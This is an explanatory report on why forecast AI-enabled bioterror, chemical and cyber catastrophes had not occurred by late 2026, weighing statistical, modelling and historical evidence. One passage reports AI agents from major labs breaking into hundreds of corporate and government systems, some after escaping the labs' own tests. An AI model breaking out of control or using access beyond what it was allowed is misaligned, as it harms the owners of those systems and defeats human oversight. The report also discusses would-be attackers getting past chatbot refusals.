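# Why predicted AI misuse catastrophes have not occurred

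## What was predicted, what has not happened, and the proposed explanations

Since 2019, AI researchers, company heads and officials have warned that people would soon use artificial intelligence to cause mass deaths or crippling cyberattacks. Most of the warnings concern large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from very large amounts of text and answer questions in ordinary language. A frequent warning is that a chatbot could guide someone with little training through making and releasing a dangerous pathogen. Others concern chemical weapons, bombs and hacking.

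As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly reported an attack on that scale in which AI played a part, although there is plenty of evidence of smaller misuse. Perhaps the warnings were wrong about what holds attackers back, AI companies' safeguards worked, or hardly anyone wants to carry out such an attack. Attackers may also be slow to take up new technology, or AI systems may not have been good enough until recently. Future risk depends on which explanation is right, because better AI changes the danger only a little if would-be mass murderers are very rare, but a great deal if they were waiting for it.

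### Five warnings

In April 2023 (the date given in Bloomberg's *The Threat of AI-Made Bioweapons*), Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, carried a small black box into a building next to the White House to brief officials. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024) reported that the box held a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could start a pandemic if someone assembled them correctly, and that an AI chatbot had given him the recipe. According to a commentary from RAND, a research institute, Casagrande said the chatbot had also offered ideas about weather conditions and targets.

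Casagrande's claim was about 2023 and had no deadline. He showed that a chatbot could name ingredients to someone who already had the expertise to judge its answers, and he left the ingredients in their tubes. Some retellings claim more than this. *AI Is Making It Easier to Build a Biological Weapon* (Hiebert, 2025) names the chatbot as Claude and treats the demonstration as confirmation that anyone with an internet connection can now conceivably create a weapon of mass destruction. That conclusion skips every step between a box of ingredients and a weapon, and the dispute is mostly about those steps.

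Three months after the briefing, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave a Senate subcommittee a time frame for a similar worry. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023) describes a six-month study by Anthropic and outside biosecurity experts of steps in biological weapons production that require knowledge that can't be found on Google or in textbooks. The AI systems of the day could fill in some of those steps, "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei extrapolated from this a substantial risk that, without appropriate guardrails, AI systems would be able to fill in all the missing pieces within two to three years. He testified on 25 July 2023, so that period ran from July 2025 to July 2026.

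State of AI, which publishes an annual report on the field, predicted that an AI cyberattack would lead to an emergency session of an international security body, and set October 2026 as the date for grading the prediction.

Amodei returned to the subject in an essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, but gave no date for an attack. He worried that there might be many malicious but otherwise average people, and that if they had an easy way to kill millions, "sooner or later one of them will do it" (quoted in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, February 2026).

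The most recent of the five comes from Stephen Casper, a computer scientist and co-author of a 2026 "pre-mortem" from Harvard's Belfer Center. (In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a failure has already happened and work backwards to its causes.) In an interview for the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, Casper said that something is eventually going to happen, with credible risks "within months, or a year or two, if not now". He thought that around Christmas 2026 an AI system that anyone can download might match the hacking skills of two leading models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

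### Forecasts of events and forecasts of capability

An event forecast is a prediction that somebody will do something by some date, and it fails if nobody does. A capability forecast is a prediction about what AI systems will be able to do by some date. A lack of attacks is poor evidence that a capability forecast has failed, because people don't do most of the harm they could.

In his 2023 testimony, Amodei forecast that, without guardrails, AI systems "will be able to" supply missing knowledge that would give a wider range of people the technical capability for a large biological attack. He did not predict that any of them would attack, and he described guardrails that Anthropic had already added. The number of attacks therefore cannot show whether he was wrong. That would require testing the systems of 2025 and 2026 with their safeguards off to see whether they could supply the missing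 knowledge.

Others soon dropped the condition when they repeated the warning. The spoken sentence quoted in the Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* does not mention guardrails. Fox News reported only that AI might soon make bad actors capable of biological attacks. The Indianapolis Business Journal's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons* reported Amodei's prediction that malicious actors could use AI to help develop bioweapons within two or three years. Hurried readers will take that as a forecast of bioterrorism by 2026, and those who remember it that way will count it as a failed prediction.

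Critics can fairly object that a conditional warning of "substantial risk" is very hard to refute. If the capability fails to arrive, the warning was only of a risk, and if no attack comes, the guardrails may have prevented it. Amodei also told the senators of "extraordinarily grave threats" to national security over the same two to three years, and a threat looks less grave the longer nobody acts on it. So the absence of attacks counts a little against the alarm in the testimony, though hardly at all against its main sentence.

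Casagrande's warning and Casper's remark about Christmas were also about capability. Amodei's "sooner or later" is about an event, but it has no date, so it can never be overdue. The *State of AI* prediction has both an event and a deadline, but the event is an emergency session of diplomats, which could follow an attack that kills nobody. None of the five is a dated forecast of a mass-casualty attack, so it is harder than it sounds to prove that the predictions failed.

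### What counts as a catastrophe, and what is known

Casper and his co-authors count a terrorism incident as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. Casper told the Harvard Gazette that they chose those figures because existing definitions of a "critical incident" or "critical risk" from frontier AI use some of the same thresholds. From here on, *misuse catastrophe* means any deliberate use of AI by people that causes harm above either threshold, whether the motive is political or criminal.

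The threshold for a catastrophe is lower than the word suggests. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 14 people and severely injuring 50 by Transformer's count. A similar attack carried out with AI help would qualify. The anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people in the United States, would fall below the threshold for deaths. The pandemic Casagrande describes would be larger than either attack by orders of magnitude.

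Casper states that there have been no major incidents of biological or chemical terrorism so far. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026), dated 2 December 2026, is the latest assessment of terrorism in general. Juelich interviewed former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, who told her that they had used AI for years, including to make bombs more lethal. She judged that the known cases have not yet reached the catastrophic threshold that AI safety experts warn about. Her interviews also reveal a limit of the definition, which applies to single incidents. If AI made a long insurgency somewhat deadlier, the extra deaths could exceed fifty over several years without any one attack meeting the definition.

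There have been many smaller cases. Novinky.cz's *S plánováním útoků pomáhala AI. Potvrzeno přes 70 mrtvých* reported in November 2026 that Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that tracks extremists' use of technology, has counted more than 30 publicly known cases in which it believes people used AI to prepare or carry out violence. It links these cases to more than 70 deaths, though such links may be loose. One case that came up at the same public hearing in Britain was the shooting at Tumbler Ridge in Canada, in which eight people died. OpenAI had blocked the attacker's account eight months earlier. Other plots never reach violence. *"Tell me how to make a bomb": Terrorist use of conversational AI*, from ICCT, a counter-terrorism institute in The Hague, opens with a teenager arrested in Montreal on suspicion of planning a school attack with the help of AI.

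It is less certain that AI-assisted hacking has caused no catastrophe. Casper mentions plenty of AI-assisted hacks. Hacking losses are spread over many victims, who do not always disclose them, so a total above a billion dollars could go unreported. There is no publicly known case in which AI misuse caused an agreed loss of that size.

During 2026, AI agents (systems that act on a computer by themselves) from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into hundreds of corporate and government systems, according to the Harvard Gazette. Some had escaped from the laboratories' own tests. This report doesn't count these incidents as misuse because nobody was misusing the agents. They are evidence of what the agents can do, but they were failures of control, so they are not evidence of how many people want to use AI for an attack or what stops them.

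### Five explanations

Much of the argument is about how much AI adds to what people can already do. *Uplift* is how much better a person does a task with AI than with other available means, such as a search engine. *Marginal risk* is the risk a technology adds beyond that of existing technology. A chatbot that can only recite a textbook gives almost no uplift to someone who owns the textbook, and early sceptics of AI-enabled bioterrorism made similar arguments. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that evaluates biological risk, disagreed in *Transformer*, saying that getting all the information put together on request is starkly different from hunting for the pieces, probably without success.

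**The bottleneck explanation** is that the warnings were wrong about what stops attackers. The hard parts are laboratory skill, production and delivery, and better information does not get anyone past them. Much of the skill is *tacit knowledge*, which people learn from practice and from one another, not from written instructions. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), a paper on how wars outside the great powers affect the danger from AI, holds that AI can now help with planning but that major barriers to carrying out an attack remain. It also rates an increase in severity as a realistic possibility, so the bottleneck may not last. Skill and information are also harder to separate than they seem. Aum Shinrikyo managed to make sarin but then, as the biosecurity researcher David Manheim put it in Transformer, failed to work out where and how to release it. A chatbot might help with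 that kind of planning.

**The safeguards explanation** is that refusals, monitoring or other defences stopped attacks that would otherwise have happened. Developers use *refusal training* to teach a model to decline harmful requests. They also add *classifiers*, separate programs that screen requests or answers and block those flagged as dangerous, and they watch for users who keep making such requests. Most of these defences work only while the developer runs the model on its own machines. Anyone can download the parameters (the numbers set by training) of an *open-weight model*, so the developer can neither monitor its use nor withdraw it. Casper says the full set of defences makes a closed model very secure against consistent misuse, but that some closed models have weaker protection and open ones are hard to protect at all. He does not credit safeguards with having prevented a catastrophe.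 Showing that they had would require evidence of would-be attackers who gave up after a refusal. *Displacement*, when a blocked user moves to another account, model or method, would undo the benefit.

If safeguards did work, their success would make the warnings that prompted them look false. This is popularly called the **prevention paradox**, though epidemiologists use the phrase in a different, technical sense. It is a reply to James Lewis, who in CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* calls AI the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong. Lewis was writing about threats to human existence, a larger claim than a misuse catastrophe, but one of his examples fits the paradox closely. A pundit said in 2019 that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions in a short time, and Lewis replies that Covid-19 killed 7 million over three years. Governments closed schools and borders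 in those years and vaccinated billions of people, so the lower figure does not by itself show that the pundit misjudged the danger. But anyone whose prediction failed can invoke the paradox, so it is persuasive only with separate evidence that the precautions stopped something.

**The few-attackers explanation** is that hardly anyone who could cause a catastrophe wants to. "Most people don't want to do terrorism," Manheim told Transformer. "They're busy." Steph Batalis, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said that people with the relevant skills do not necessarily want to use a bioweapon. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences a year, and biological attacks remain extremely rare. Amodei's essay contradicts this explanation, since he fears that many people are malicious and have so far lacked the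 means.

According to the **slow-adoption explanation**, people with a motive to misuse AI take years to adopt new technology, or they keep to methods they know. Byman and Subrahmanian hold a version of this view in CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, published in July 2026. They expect terrorists to rely on commercial and open-source tools and exploit them opportunistically, with results that are "cumulative rather than revolutionary". *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* adds that terrorists have historically favoured technology that is cheap, reliable and easy to adapt. Juelich's interviews are evidence against a long delay for at least one group. Her sources dated Boko Haram's use of AI to 2023, within about a year of ChatGPT's release.

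**The not-yet explanation** is that AI systems could not yet do what the warnings described, in which case we cannot infer anything about later systems from the absence of attacks. This is plausible for the early years, when OpenAI held back a text generator as limited as GPT-2 for fear of misuse, and Amodei himself found only "nascent" signs of risk in 2023. An article excerpted in Homeland Security News Wire's *History of Hype and the Possibility of a Dystopian Future* applies the same reasoning to the present. After the attacks of September 2001, American leaders feared terrorists with weapons of mass destruction, but terrorists produced only crude ones. The article treats that fear as hype, yet still concludes that AI and synthetic biology will likely let terrorists create pathogens, partly because the warnings now come from industry leaders rather than politicians. That is weak support,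 since those leaders also benefit when people think their products are powerful.

### Biology, hacking and bombing

More than one of these explanations can be true. A catastrophe requires someone who wants to cause one, turns to AI, finds a system able to help, gets past its defences and then succeeds at the practical work. An attempt can fail at any of these points. If, for illustration, each of four obstacles stopped nine in ten of the would-be attackers who reached it, one in 10,000 would get past all four. Removing one obstacle would raise the figure to one in 1,000, which is ten times higher but still rare. Proof that safeguards cut the danger tenfold would therefore not prove that a catastrophe would have happened without them.

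Real obstacles are not independent of one another. The people who want to kill thousands and the people who know enough biology to try are mostly different people, and much of the worry about AI is that it might give the first group some of the second group's knowledge. In biology, then, the few-attackers and bottleneck explanations are both plausible. Batalis puts the number of biological attacks in all of history at fewer than a couple of dozen, too few to tell whether knowledge is the real barrier.

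Hacking, by contrast, needs no laboratory, makes money, and is already practised by many criminals. Batalis points to a "huge sample size" of successful and failed attacks. It is therefore hard to argue that a lack of willing attackers or of physical skill has prevented a catastrophe. Defences, slow adoption and the difficulty of doing a billion dollars of damage with one intrusion have to explain more of why none has occurred.

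Terrorists have long had a motive to use bombs and have long known how to make them. According to Byman and Subrahmanian, guns and bombs account for over 80% of terrorist attacks. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that AI laboratories should give these conventional threats about as much importance as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. A group aligned with al-Qaeda already used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the explosion near the Red Fort in Delhi in November 2025, according to Tech Against Terrorism findings reported by McElroy (2026) in *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks*. It is unclear how much chatbots add to the risk, because people built bombs long before chatbots existed. The group's engineer also used YouTube, according to Head Topics' *Southport Inquiry*.

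## What a count of zero can show

The absence of any known misuse catastrophe counts more heavily against a forecast that implied many of them than against one that implied few. A prediction of one a month has plainly failed, but a few years without one are almost no evidence against a prediction of one a century.

### Forecasts that a zero rules out

Statisticians often model rare events with the Poisson distribution, which assumes that the events happen independently of one another at a steady average rate. The chance of seeing none is then

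P(0) = exp(−rate × years)

where exp(−x) stands for the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power −x. At an average of one event a year, the chance of a year without any is 37%, and the chance of three such years in a row is 5%.

The *rule of three* comes from that last figure. If no events happen in a given number of years, the 95% upper bound on the yearly rate is 3 divided by the number of years, because any higher rate would have left less than a 5% chance of seeing none. Hanley, a statistician, published a medical version in 1983: if none of n patients suffers a complication, doctors can be 95% confident that the risk is at most 3 in n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends the rule to surgeons, so they don't mistake a run of trouble-free operations for proof that a technique is safe.

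OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, about 3.7 years before December 2026. By the usual 95% standard, a count of zero over that period rules out only forecasts of more than about 0.8 catastrophes a year (3 divided by 3.7), or four every five years. Counting from GPT-2's release in 2019 lowers the bound to about 0.4 a year, which is still one every two and a half years.

This bound applies to the average rate over the whole period, but AI systems improved a great deal during it. If the rate rose steadily from zero in March 2023, a count of zero is consistent with a current rate of up to 1.6 a year, twice the bound on the average. The not-yet explanation might hold that only systems from the past twelve months could have helped an attacker. In that case, there is only one year of relevant evidence and the bound is 3 a year.

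Experts' estimates are mostly much lower. Two figures from an expert survey are 0.3% and 1.5% a year. The chance of no catastrophe in 3.7 years is 98.9% at the lower rate and 94.6% at the higher one, which gives a likelihood ratio (the first chance divided by the second) of about 1.05. Someone who thought the two rates equally plausible in 2023 should now give the lower one a probability of 51%, even though the other is five times as high. A century without a catastrophe would favour the lower rate by only 3.3 to 1, and it would take about 250 years to reach 20 to 1.

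Bolder forecasts have lost more credibility. Suppose one person in March 2023 gave a 70% chance of a catastrophe by now, and another was certain that none would happen. The first gave a 30% chance of no catastrophe and the second gave 100%, so the count of zero favours the second by 3.3 to 1. Someone who began undecided between them should now give the second a 77% probability of being right. The first forecaster's loss is real but far from a refutation, and it applies only to people who gave a figure that high.

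A Bayesian calculation combines the evidence with a starting estimate, called a prior. If the prior for the annual rate is an exponential distribution with a mean of 1%, the mean falls to 0.96% after 3.7 years without a catastrophe. Analysts who don't want to commit to a starting estimate can use a "noninformative" prior, but two common choices give best estimates of 0.27 and 0.14 catastrophes a year from the same evidence. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback) warns that such priors can give conflicting advice and recommends using whatever real information exists. It also warns that deliberately cautious estimates can backfire when used in later decisions. An official who treated the 0.8 upper bound as a best guess would plan for a catastrophe every fifteen months.

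*Unprecedented catastrophes have non-canonical probabilities*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, goes further and argues that without past events, an estimate reflects only how the analyst chose to model the world. That is too strong for high rates, because a count of zero rules them out. It is about right for rates below 10% a year, because no rate in that range makes a count of zero more than 1.5 times as likely as another does. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, likewise finds little empirical evidence behind estimates of AI catastrophe, and suggests that policymakers use other ways of expressing uncertainty alongside probabilities.

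### Why the total does not reveal its causes

Even an exact figure for the annual rate would leave open why it was low. A simple model treats the rate as a product:

catastrophes a year = would-be attackers a year × share who get AI help × share of those who succeed

It ignores people who would succeed without AI. The first factor would be small if there were few attackers. Safeguards would lower the second, but so would slow adoption of chatbots. The third is small if laboratory work and delivery are the main obstacles, or if the AI is not yet good enough to help. The table gives invented numbers for three possible worlds.

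| Invented world | Would-be attackers a year | Share who get AI help | Share of those who succeed | Catastrophes a year | Catastrophes a year without safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many attackers, strong safeguards | 1,000 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01 | 1 |
| Few attackers | 10 | 100% | 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Many attackers, hard practical steps | 1,000 | 100% | 0.001% | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Each of these worlds averages one catastrophe a century and has a 96% chance of none in 3.7 years, so no one could tell them apart by counting catastrophes alone. The difference matters to a government deciding whether to require safeguards, because removing safeguards would bring a catastrophe every year in the world where many attackers face strong ones, but would change nothing in the worlds where there are few attackers or where the practical steps stop nearly everyone.

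A count of zero depends on three unknown factors, and more years of zeros do not separate them. To do that, researchers have to measure at least some of the factors directly, for instance by counting failed attempts or by testing how much AI helps people in a laboratory.

### The GovAI model

*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, a survey of how scholars estimate existential hazards, covers toy models like this one and finds benefits and limitations in every method. One benefit of toy models is that outsiders can see their inputs. Two sceptics of AI doom, writing in Breakthrough Journal, ask for scrutiny of the pathways, assumptions and mathematics behind precise-looking claims of catastrophic risk. Righetti (2025) provides a much fuller product model for them to scrutinise in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from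 the research organisation GovAI.

AI companies test their models on biological tasks, but the scores don't directly measure risk. Righetti converts test scores into an estimate of risk for one scenario, in which up to five people engineer a virus and cause an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. This scenario covers only part of the risk, because its threshold is far above the 50 deaths or serious injuries that define a misuse catastrophe, and because it leaves out states, larger groups, anthrax and chemical weapons.

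The model multiplies six factors:

- the number of people with a given education and enough money
- the share who could make the virus in a working laboratory
- the share of those who would also overcome obstacles outside the laboratory, such as detection
- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic
- the number of deaths if it does

Righetti estimates most of these separately for about 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology, 20 million with bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and 200 million others. He draws on population statistics, case studies, comparisons with other crimes and other kinds of skilled work, interviews and a forecasting survey. Most of the answers are ranges, so he runs 100,000 simulations, each of which draws a value for every factor. In the baseline result, 89,000 people could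 make such a virus and get past the obstacles, the chance of an epidemic from this source is 0.15% a year, and the expected toll is 2,000 deaths a year. The last figure averages a great many years with no deaths and a very few with millions.

Righetti then supposes that future AI systems pass two tests. In a randomised trial, AI raises the share of science graduates who can make an influenza virus in a laboratory within three months from about 1% to 11%. In the other test, judges appointed by the US national security community rate AI-assisted attack plans as satisfactory. He uses the 11% directly as the graduates' success rate. He also doubles the success rate of people with doctorates, from 20% to 40%, and doubles the share of everyone else who would try, reasoning that people are more willing to attempt something they expect to achieve.

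With those changes, the number of capable people rises elevenfold, to 981,000, while the chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, to 1.05% a year. Most of the newly capable people have no doctorate, and Righetti thinks they are less likely to try than trained biologists. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, before any safeguards.

The absence of such an epidemic since GPT-4 cannot show which of these two situations the world has been in. The chance of having none in 3.7 years is 99.4% at the baseline rate and 96.2% at the higher one. Righetti's 90% range for the higher rate runs from 0.15% to 12.75% a year, and even at 12.75% the chance of having none would have been 62%.

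Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with excellent records of prediction) reviewed the model and gave their own figures. One expert was Casagrande, who had carried the box of test tubes to the White House briefing. The eleven reviewers' median estimate of the chance of an epidemic was 0.1% a year at the baseline and 0.6% with the AI abilities, close to Righetti's own answers. But they had read a draft of his reasoning first, so their agreement is weaker support than independent estimates would be. For some factors, the reviewers' ranges did not overlap.

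### When the steps are not independent

Multiplying the shares of people who pass each step gives the right answer only if each share describes the people who passed the step before. An easy mistake is to use shares of the whole population, which treats the steps as independent and can produce a large error. Suppose an attack has three steps. One person in ten is skilled enough to pass each step 90% of the time, and everyone else passes each step 1% of the time. About 10% of the whole population would pass any one step, so multiplying the three shares suggests that one person in 1,000 would succeed. The true figure is about 7%, roughly seventy times higher, because nearly everyone who passes the first step is skilled and will probably pass the others.

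This problem affects Righetti's estimate of success outside the laboratory. Four obstacles with a 30% failure rate each would leave about 25% of people succeeding. Several reviewers pointed out that anyone who had already managed the laboratory work would be unusually capable or determined, so the figure for that group should be higher. He agreed and adjusted it by judgement, without formally modelling the correlation. His report gives 50% for novices in the text but uses 26% or 33% in the tables. This roughly twofold difference matters little because his range for how many people would try spans a factor of a hundred.

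Persistence also links the steps. In the survey that Righetti used, respondents expected only about one in twenty people who spent a month on such a project to continue for a year. Yet people willing to work for at least a year accounted for 63% of the success that respondents expected from science graduates. The people most likely to finish the laboratory work may also be the most likely to keep trying after a chatbot refuses them, so a safeguard that turned away 99% of the people who asked could stop a much smaller share of the dangerous ones.

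Motive and ability seldom occur in the same person, so multiplying their population averages overstates the risk. But if people become more willing to try as success becomes more likely, a model that holds motive fixed understates the effect of AI. Righetti tested how much that could matter. When only the laboratory success rate of science graduates was raised, to 10%, expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year. When only the share who would try was raised, to one in a million, they stayed below 33,000. With both changes, they passed 100,000.

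Multiplying cautious upper bounds for every factor is also unsafe. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* notes that when analysts combine several bounds from the rule of three, the pessimism compounds beyond the 5% level intended for each. Multiplying six worst cases would give an alarmingly high estimate, but all six occurring together would be much less likely than any one of them.

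### Can outcomes refute the claim that safeguards were necessary?

Computer security has faced a similar problem for decades, since most accounts with weak passwords are not robbed on any given day. Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research argued in "Unfalsifiability of security claims" (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2016) that no observation can refute the claim that a security measure is necessary.

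Herley reasons that a break-in proves a system was insecure, but no length of time without one proves that it is secure, because a break-in may still come. The claim that a long password is necessary for security therefore can't be refuted. Refuting it would require an account that is secure without a long password, and nobody can observe that an account is secure. Herley had used a six-letter password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, and by this logic even that does not count against the claim. A single successful attack on an account with a long password would, however, refute the claim that long passwords are *sufficient*.

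People often retreat to the weaker claim that a measure improves security. Herley gives three reasons why they can keep making this claim even when users with and without the measure fare equally well. The measure may be a second line of defence, like lifeboats on a ship that has not sunk. Attackers may have found an easier way in, and the measure would matter if that way closed. Or the attack may be so rare that a comparison would need millions of users over several years. New threats can therefore always justify adding precautions that no experience can justify dropping. He notes that people have used such claims to defend password rules and to argue that mass surveillance is necessary against terrorism.

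Much of this carries over to AI. Someone who claims that safeguards were necessary to prevent a catastrophe can explain a quiet period without them by saying that the attack has not come yet. If safeguards are in place, the prevention paradox protects the claim, because the quiet can be credited to them. Herley's three reasons also apply. A refusal makes a difference only when somebody dangerous asks. Displacement could leave protected and unprotected models with equally clean records. At the rates experts give, catastrophes are so rare that comparing outcomes would take centuries.

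But his argument depends on leaving the time open. He says that a prediction becomes falsifiable once it specifies an interval, and a claim about safeguards can specify one. In the invented world with many attackers and strong safeguards, removing the safeguards would raise the rate to one catastrophe a year. If those 1,000 people had free use of an equally capable unprotected model for 3.7 years, the chance of no catastrophe would be about 2.5%, so a period without one would come close to refuting the claim that safeguards had been preventing frequent catastrophes. The more modest claim that safeguards reduce the rate from 1.5% a year to 0.3% is equally definite, but testing it by counting catastrophes would take longer than a lifetime.

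Developers can more easily measure substitutes, such as the share of dangerous requests that a classifier blocks. Herley objects that nobody can infer harm from them without a further assumption. A password that withstands more guesses, for example, protects its owner only if somebody tries to guess it. Similarly, calculating how many catastrophes a 99% block rate prevents requires the number of attackers and their chance of success, both of which are uncertain.

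None of this makes the claim false. Herley says that password rules without evidence behind them may still have value, and that the problem is the lack of feedback on whether they work. He worries most about measures that burden people repeatedly, and a safeguard that also turns away legitimate biologists would be one of those. He proposes that people who recommend a measure state the conditions under which it should make a visible difference. "A sufficiently motivated attacker" is too vague a condition, because nobody can ever show that an attacker was motivated enough. A testable version would be that people who ask a chatbot for help with an attack are less likely to attempt one if it refuses than if it complies.

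## The record of biological and chemical attacks before AI

Long before chatbots, a few groups and several governments tried to make biological or chemical weapons, and investigators later learned much about where they went wrong. Attackers who failed for lack of information might have succeeded with AI. Failures in laboratory work or in spreading the agent would support the bottleneck explanation.

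### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995 also ran the most extensive known biological weapons programme of any non-state group. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues reconstructed it in *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011) from interviews and correspondence with the cult's former leaders, some of whom were on death row. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of their research, sets out their findings in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*.

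Aum had plenty of money. It grew from a yoga studio in the mid-1980s to about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995, controlled some two dozen properties and spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. It also had a motive. After the cult's humiliating defeat in the 1990 parliamentary election, its leader, Shoko Asahara, decided to hasten the apocalypse he had been predicting.

Its staff were less impressive. Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological work, had studied veterinary medicine and then virology, but the cult chose to work with bacteria, which require different skills. Some accounts overstate Aum's expertise. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* lists microbiologists among its specialists, but Bleek says that Endo was not one, as does the arms control scholar Milton Leitenberg in *A Review of the Question of Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD) Terrorism* (2018). Part of the cult's plan may have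 depended on a difficult technique that Endo had read about as a student. Endo told colleagues that he had managed it in two weeks, but according to Leitenberg, a postdoctoral researcher in a laboratory that used the technique failed at it for six months and had to go abroad for training.

The cult first tried to make botulinum toxin, a bacterial poison. Danzig and colleagues estimate that it produced 450 tonnes of liquid. Mice exposed to it stayed healthy, and a member who fell into a tank and nearly drowned showed no signs of poisoning. In 1990 the cult sprayed the liquid from trucks anyway, near two American naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament and the Imperial Palace. Nobody seems to have fallen ill, and the authorities did not notice.

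That autumn, police arrested three of the leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The cult expected a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities, which the police knew nothing about. It resumed its work on biological weapons in 1992, this time with anthrax bacteria, but the only strain investigators have confirmed is a harmless one used in vaccines. In 1993 it sprayed this material from the roof of a building in a residential area of Tokyo. Neighbours complained about the smell and the police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. Cult members who accidentally inhaled the material reported no ill effects.

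Bleek thinks Aum most probably never had a dangerous organism. Even if it had, he expects that the cult would have struggled to grow the organism, that members would almost certainly have exposed themselves to it, and that their crude equipment would have sickened few other people. Several problems could therefore each explain the failure. Because Aum failed at an early step, its case cannot show how hard the later steps would have been for a more competent group.

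Aum had more success with chemical weapons. It made sarin and killed people with it on several occasions. The subway attack killed thirteen people and injured more than 5,500, according to *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* (Zanders, 1999). A fourteenth victim died in 2020, and many of the injured had only mild symptoms. Leitenberg notes that the cult had made the sarin in haste. The cult also used a crude method to release it, and the attack fell far short of causing the national collapse that Asahara wanted.

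Danzig explained the difference when he presented his study, saying that biologists need "a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab", while appropriately trained chemists can follow a recipe (Global Security Newswire, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). Other groups' experience suggests that following the recipe is still hard. An Iraqi insurgent network hired two chemists in succession from late 2003, and Leitenberg judges both incompetent. No terrorist group matched Aum's synthesis until Islamic State made mustard gas in 2015, about 22 years later. Islamic State controlled Mosul and could work undisturbed there, but the gas was poor and Leitenberg found no reports of deaths from it.

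Some of Aum's mistakes were errors of judgement rather than of manual skill. The cult had evidence from its own mice that the liquid was harmless but sprayed it anyway. A competent adviser or a chatbot might have told Asahara that the programme was failing, but nothing suggests that he would have listened. He concluded from the failures that the United States had exaggerated the threat of bioterrorism to lure groups like his into wasting their time.

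### The Rajneeshees and the anthrax letters

In 1984, followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated restaurant salad bars in Oregon with salmonella, hoping to keep voters at home during a county election. They made 751 people ill and killed nobody. The attack required ordinary clinical skills, which the commune had because it ran its own medical facilities. It required no special equipment to spread the bacteria because the victims served themselves. Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) cite the poisoning in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists as an example of how basic violent groups' use of biological weapons has been.

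The case shows that a group with modest skill can make hundreds of people ill with a common germ that seldom kills, but it reveals little about the skill needed for mass killing. It also shows how easily a biological attack can be mistaken for an accident. Health officials first blamed restaurant workers, and the truth came out only about a year later, after Rajneesh publicly accused his former aides.

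The anthrax letters of 2001 required much more skill. Someone posted high-quality anthrax powder to American politicians and journalists, killing five people and making seventeen others ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory, who killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. Some doubt remains, although Leitenberg treats the matter as settled. A 2011 National Academy of Sciences review found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the powder came from.

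If the FBI was right about the anthrax letters, the most technically accomplished biological attack by a non-state actor came from an insider who already had the pathogen, training and equipment, and so didn't need instructions. That fits the bottleneck explanation and suggests that screening laboratory staff might prevent more attacks than restricting information would. Although the anthrax was well made, the letters reached few people and caused fewer deaths than Aum Shinrikyo's hastily made sarin.

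### What the state programmes needed

Governments had more resources than any cult, yet they too struggled to reproduce a weapon at a second site. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, describes two Soviet cases in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. Scientists at a Russian institute designed an anthrax weapon and sent detailed protocols and samples to a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The staff there could not produce it until some of the designers came to work alongside them. Even then, it took another three years of experiments to adapt the process to the plant, the staff's knowledge and local conditions. The factory took five years to achieve production, and the final weapon differed from the original. The second case, a smallpox weapon, also required its designers on site.

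These cases are the best historical evidence that tacit knowledge matters, an idea that the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi made famous in the 1960s. Olvera gives the example of a written protocol that tells a researcher to handle a liquid gently. How gently depends on the material and the equipment, and experienced people judge it by feel. A beginner may ruin the sample without knowing why.

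Aum's failure could be due to bad management or the wrong strain. The staff at Stepnogorsk, by contrast, had the instructions, the organism, a factory and the backing of a superpower, but they still needed knowledge that visiting scientists brought. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley distinguishes several kinds of this knowledge. Individuals have personal skills, some unconscious. Teams have communal knowledge that no single member fully possesses, and it tends to disappear when the team splits up. Organisations have working habits that help or hinder learning, and those of secret programmes usually hinder it because avoiding detection comes first.

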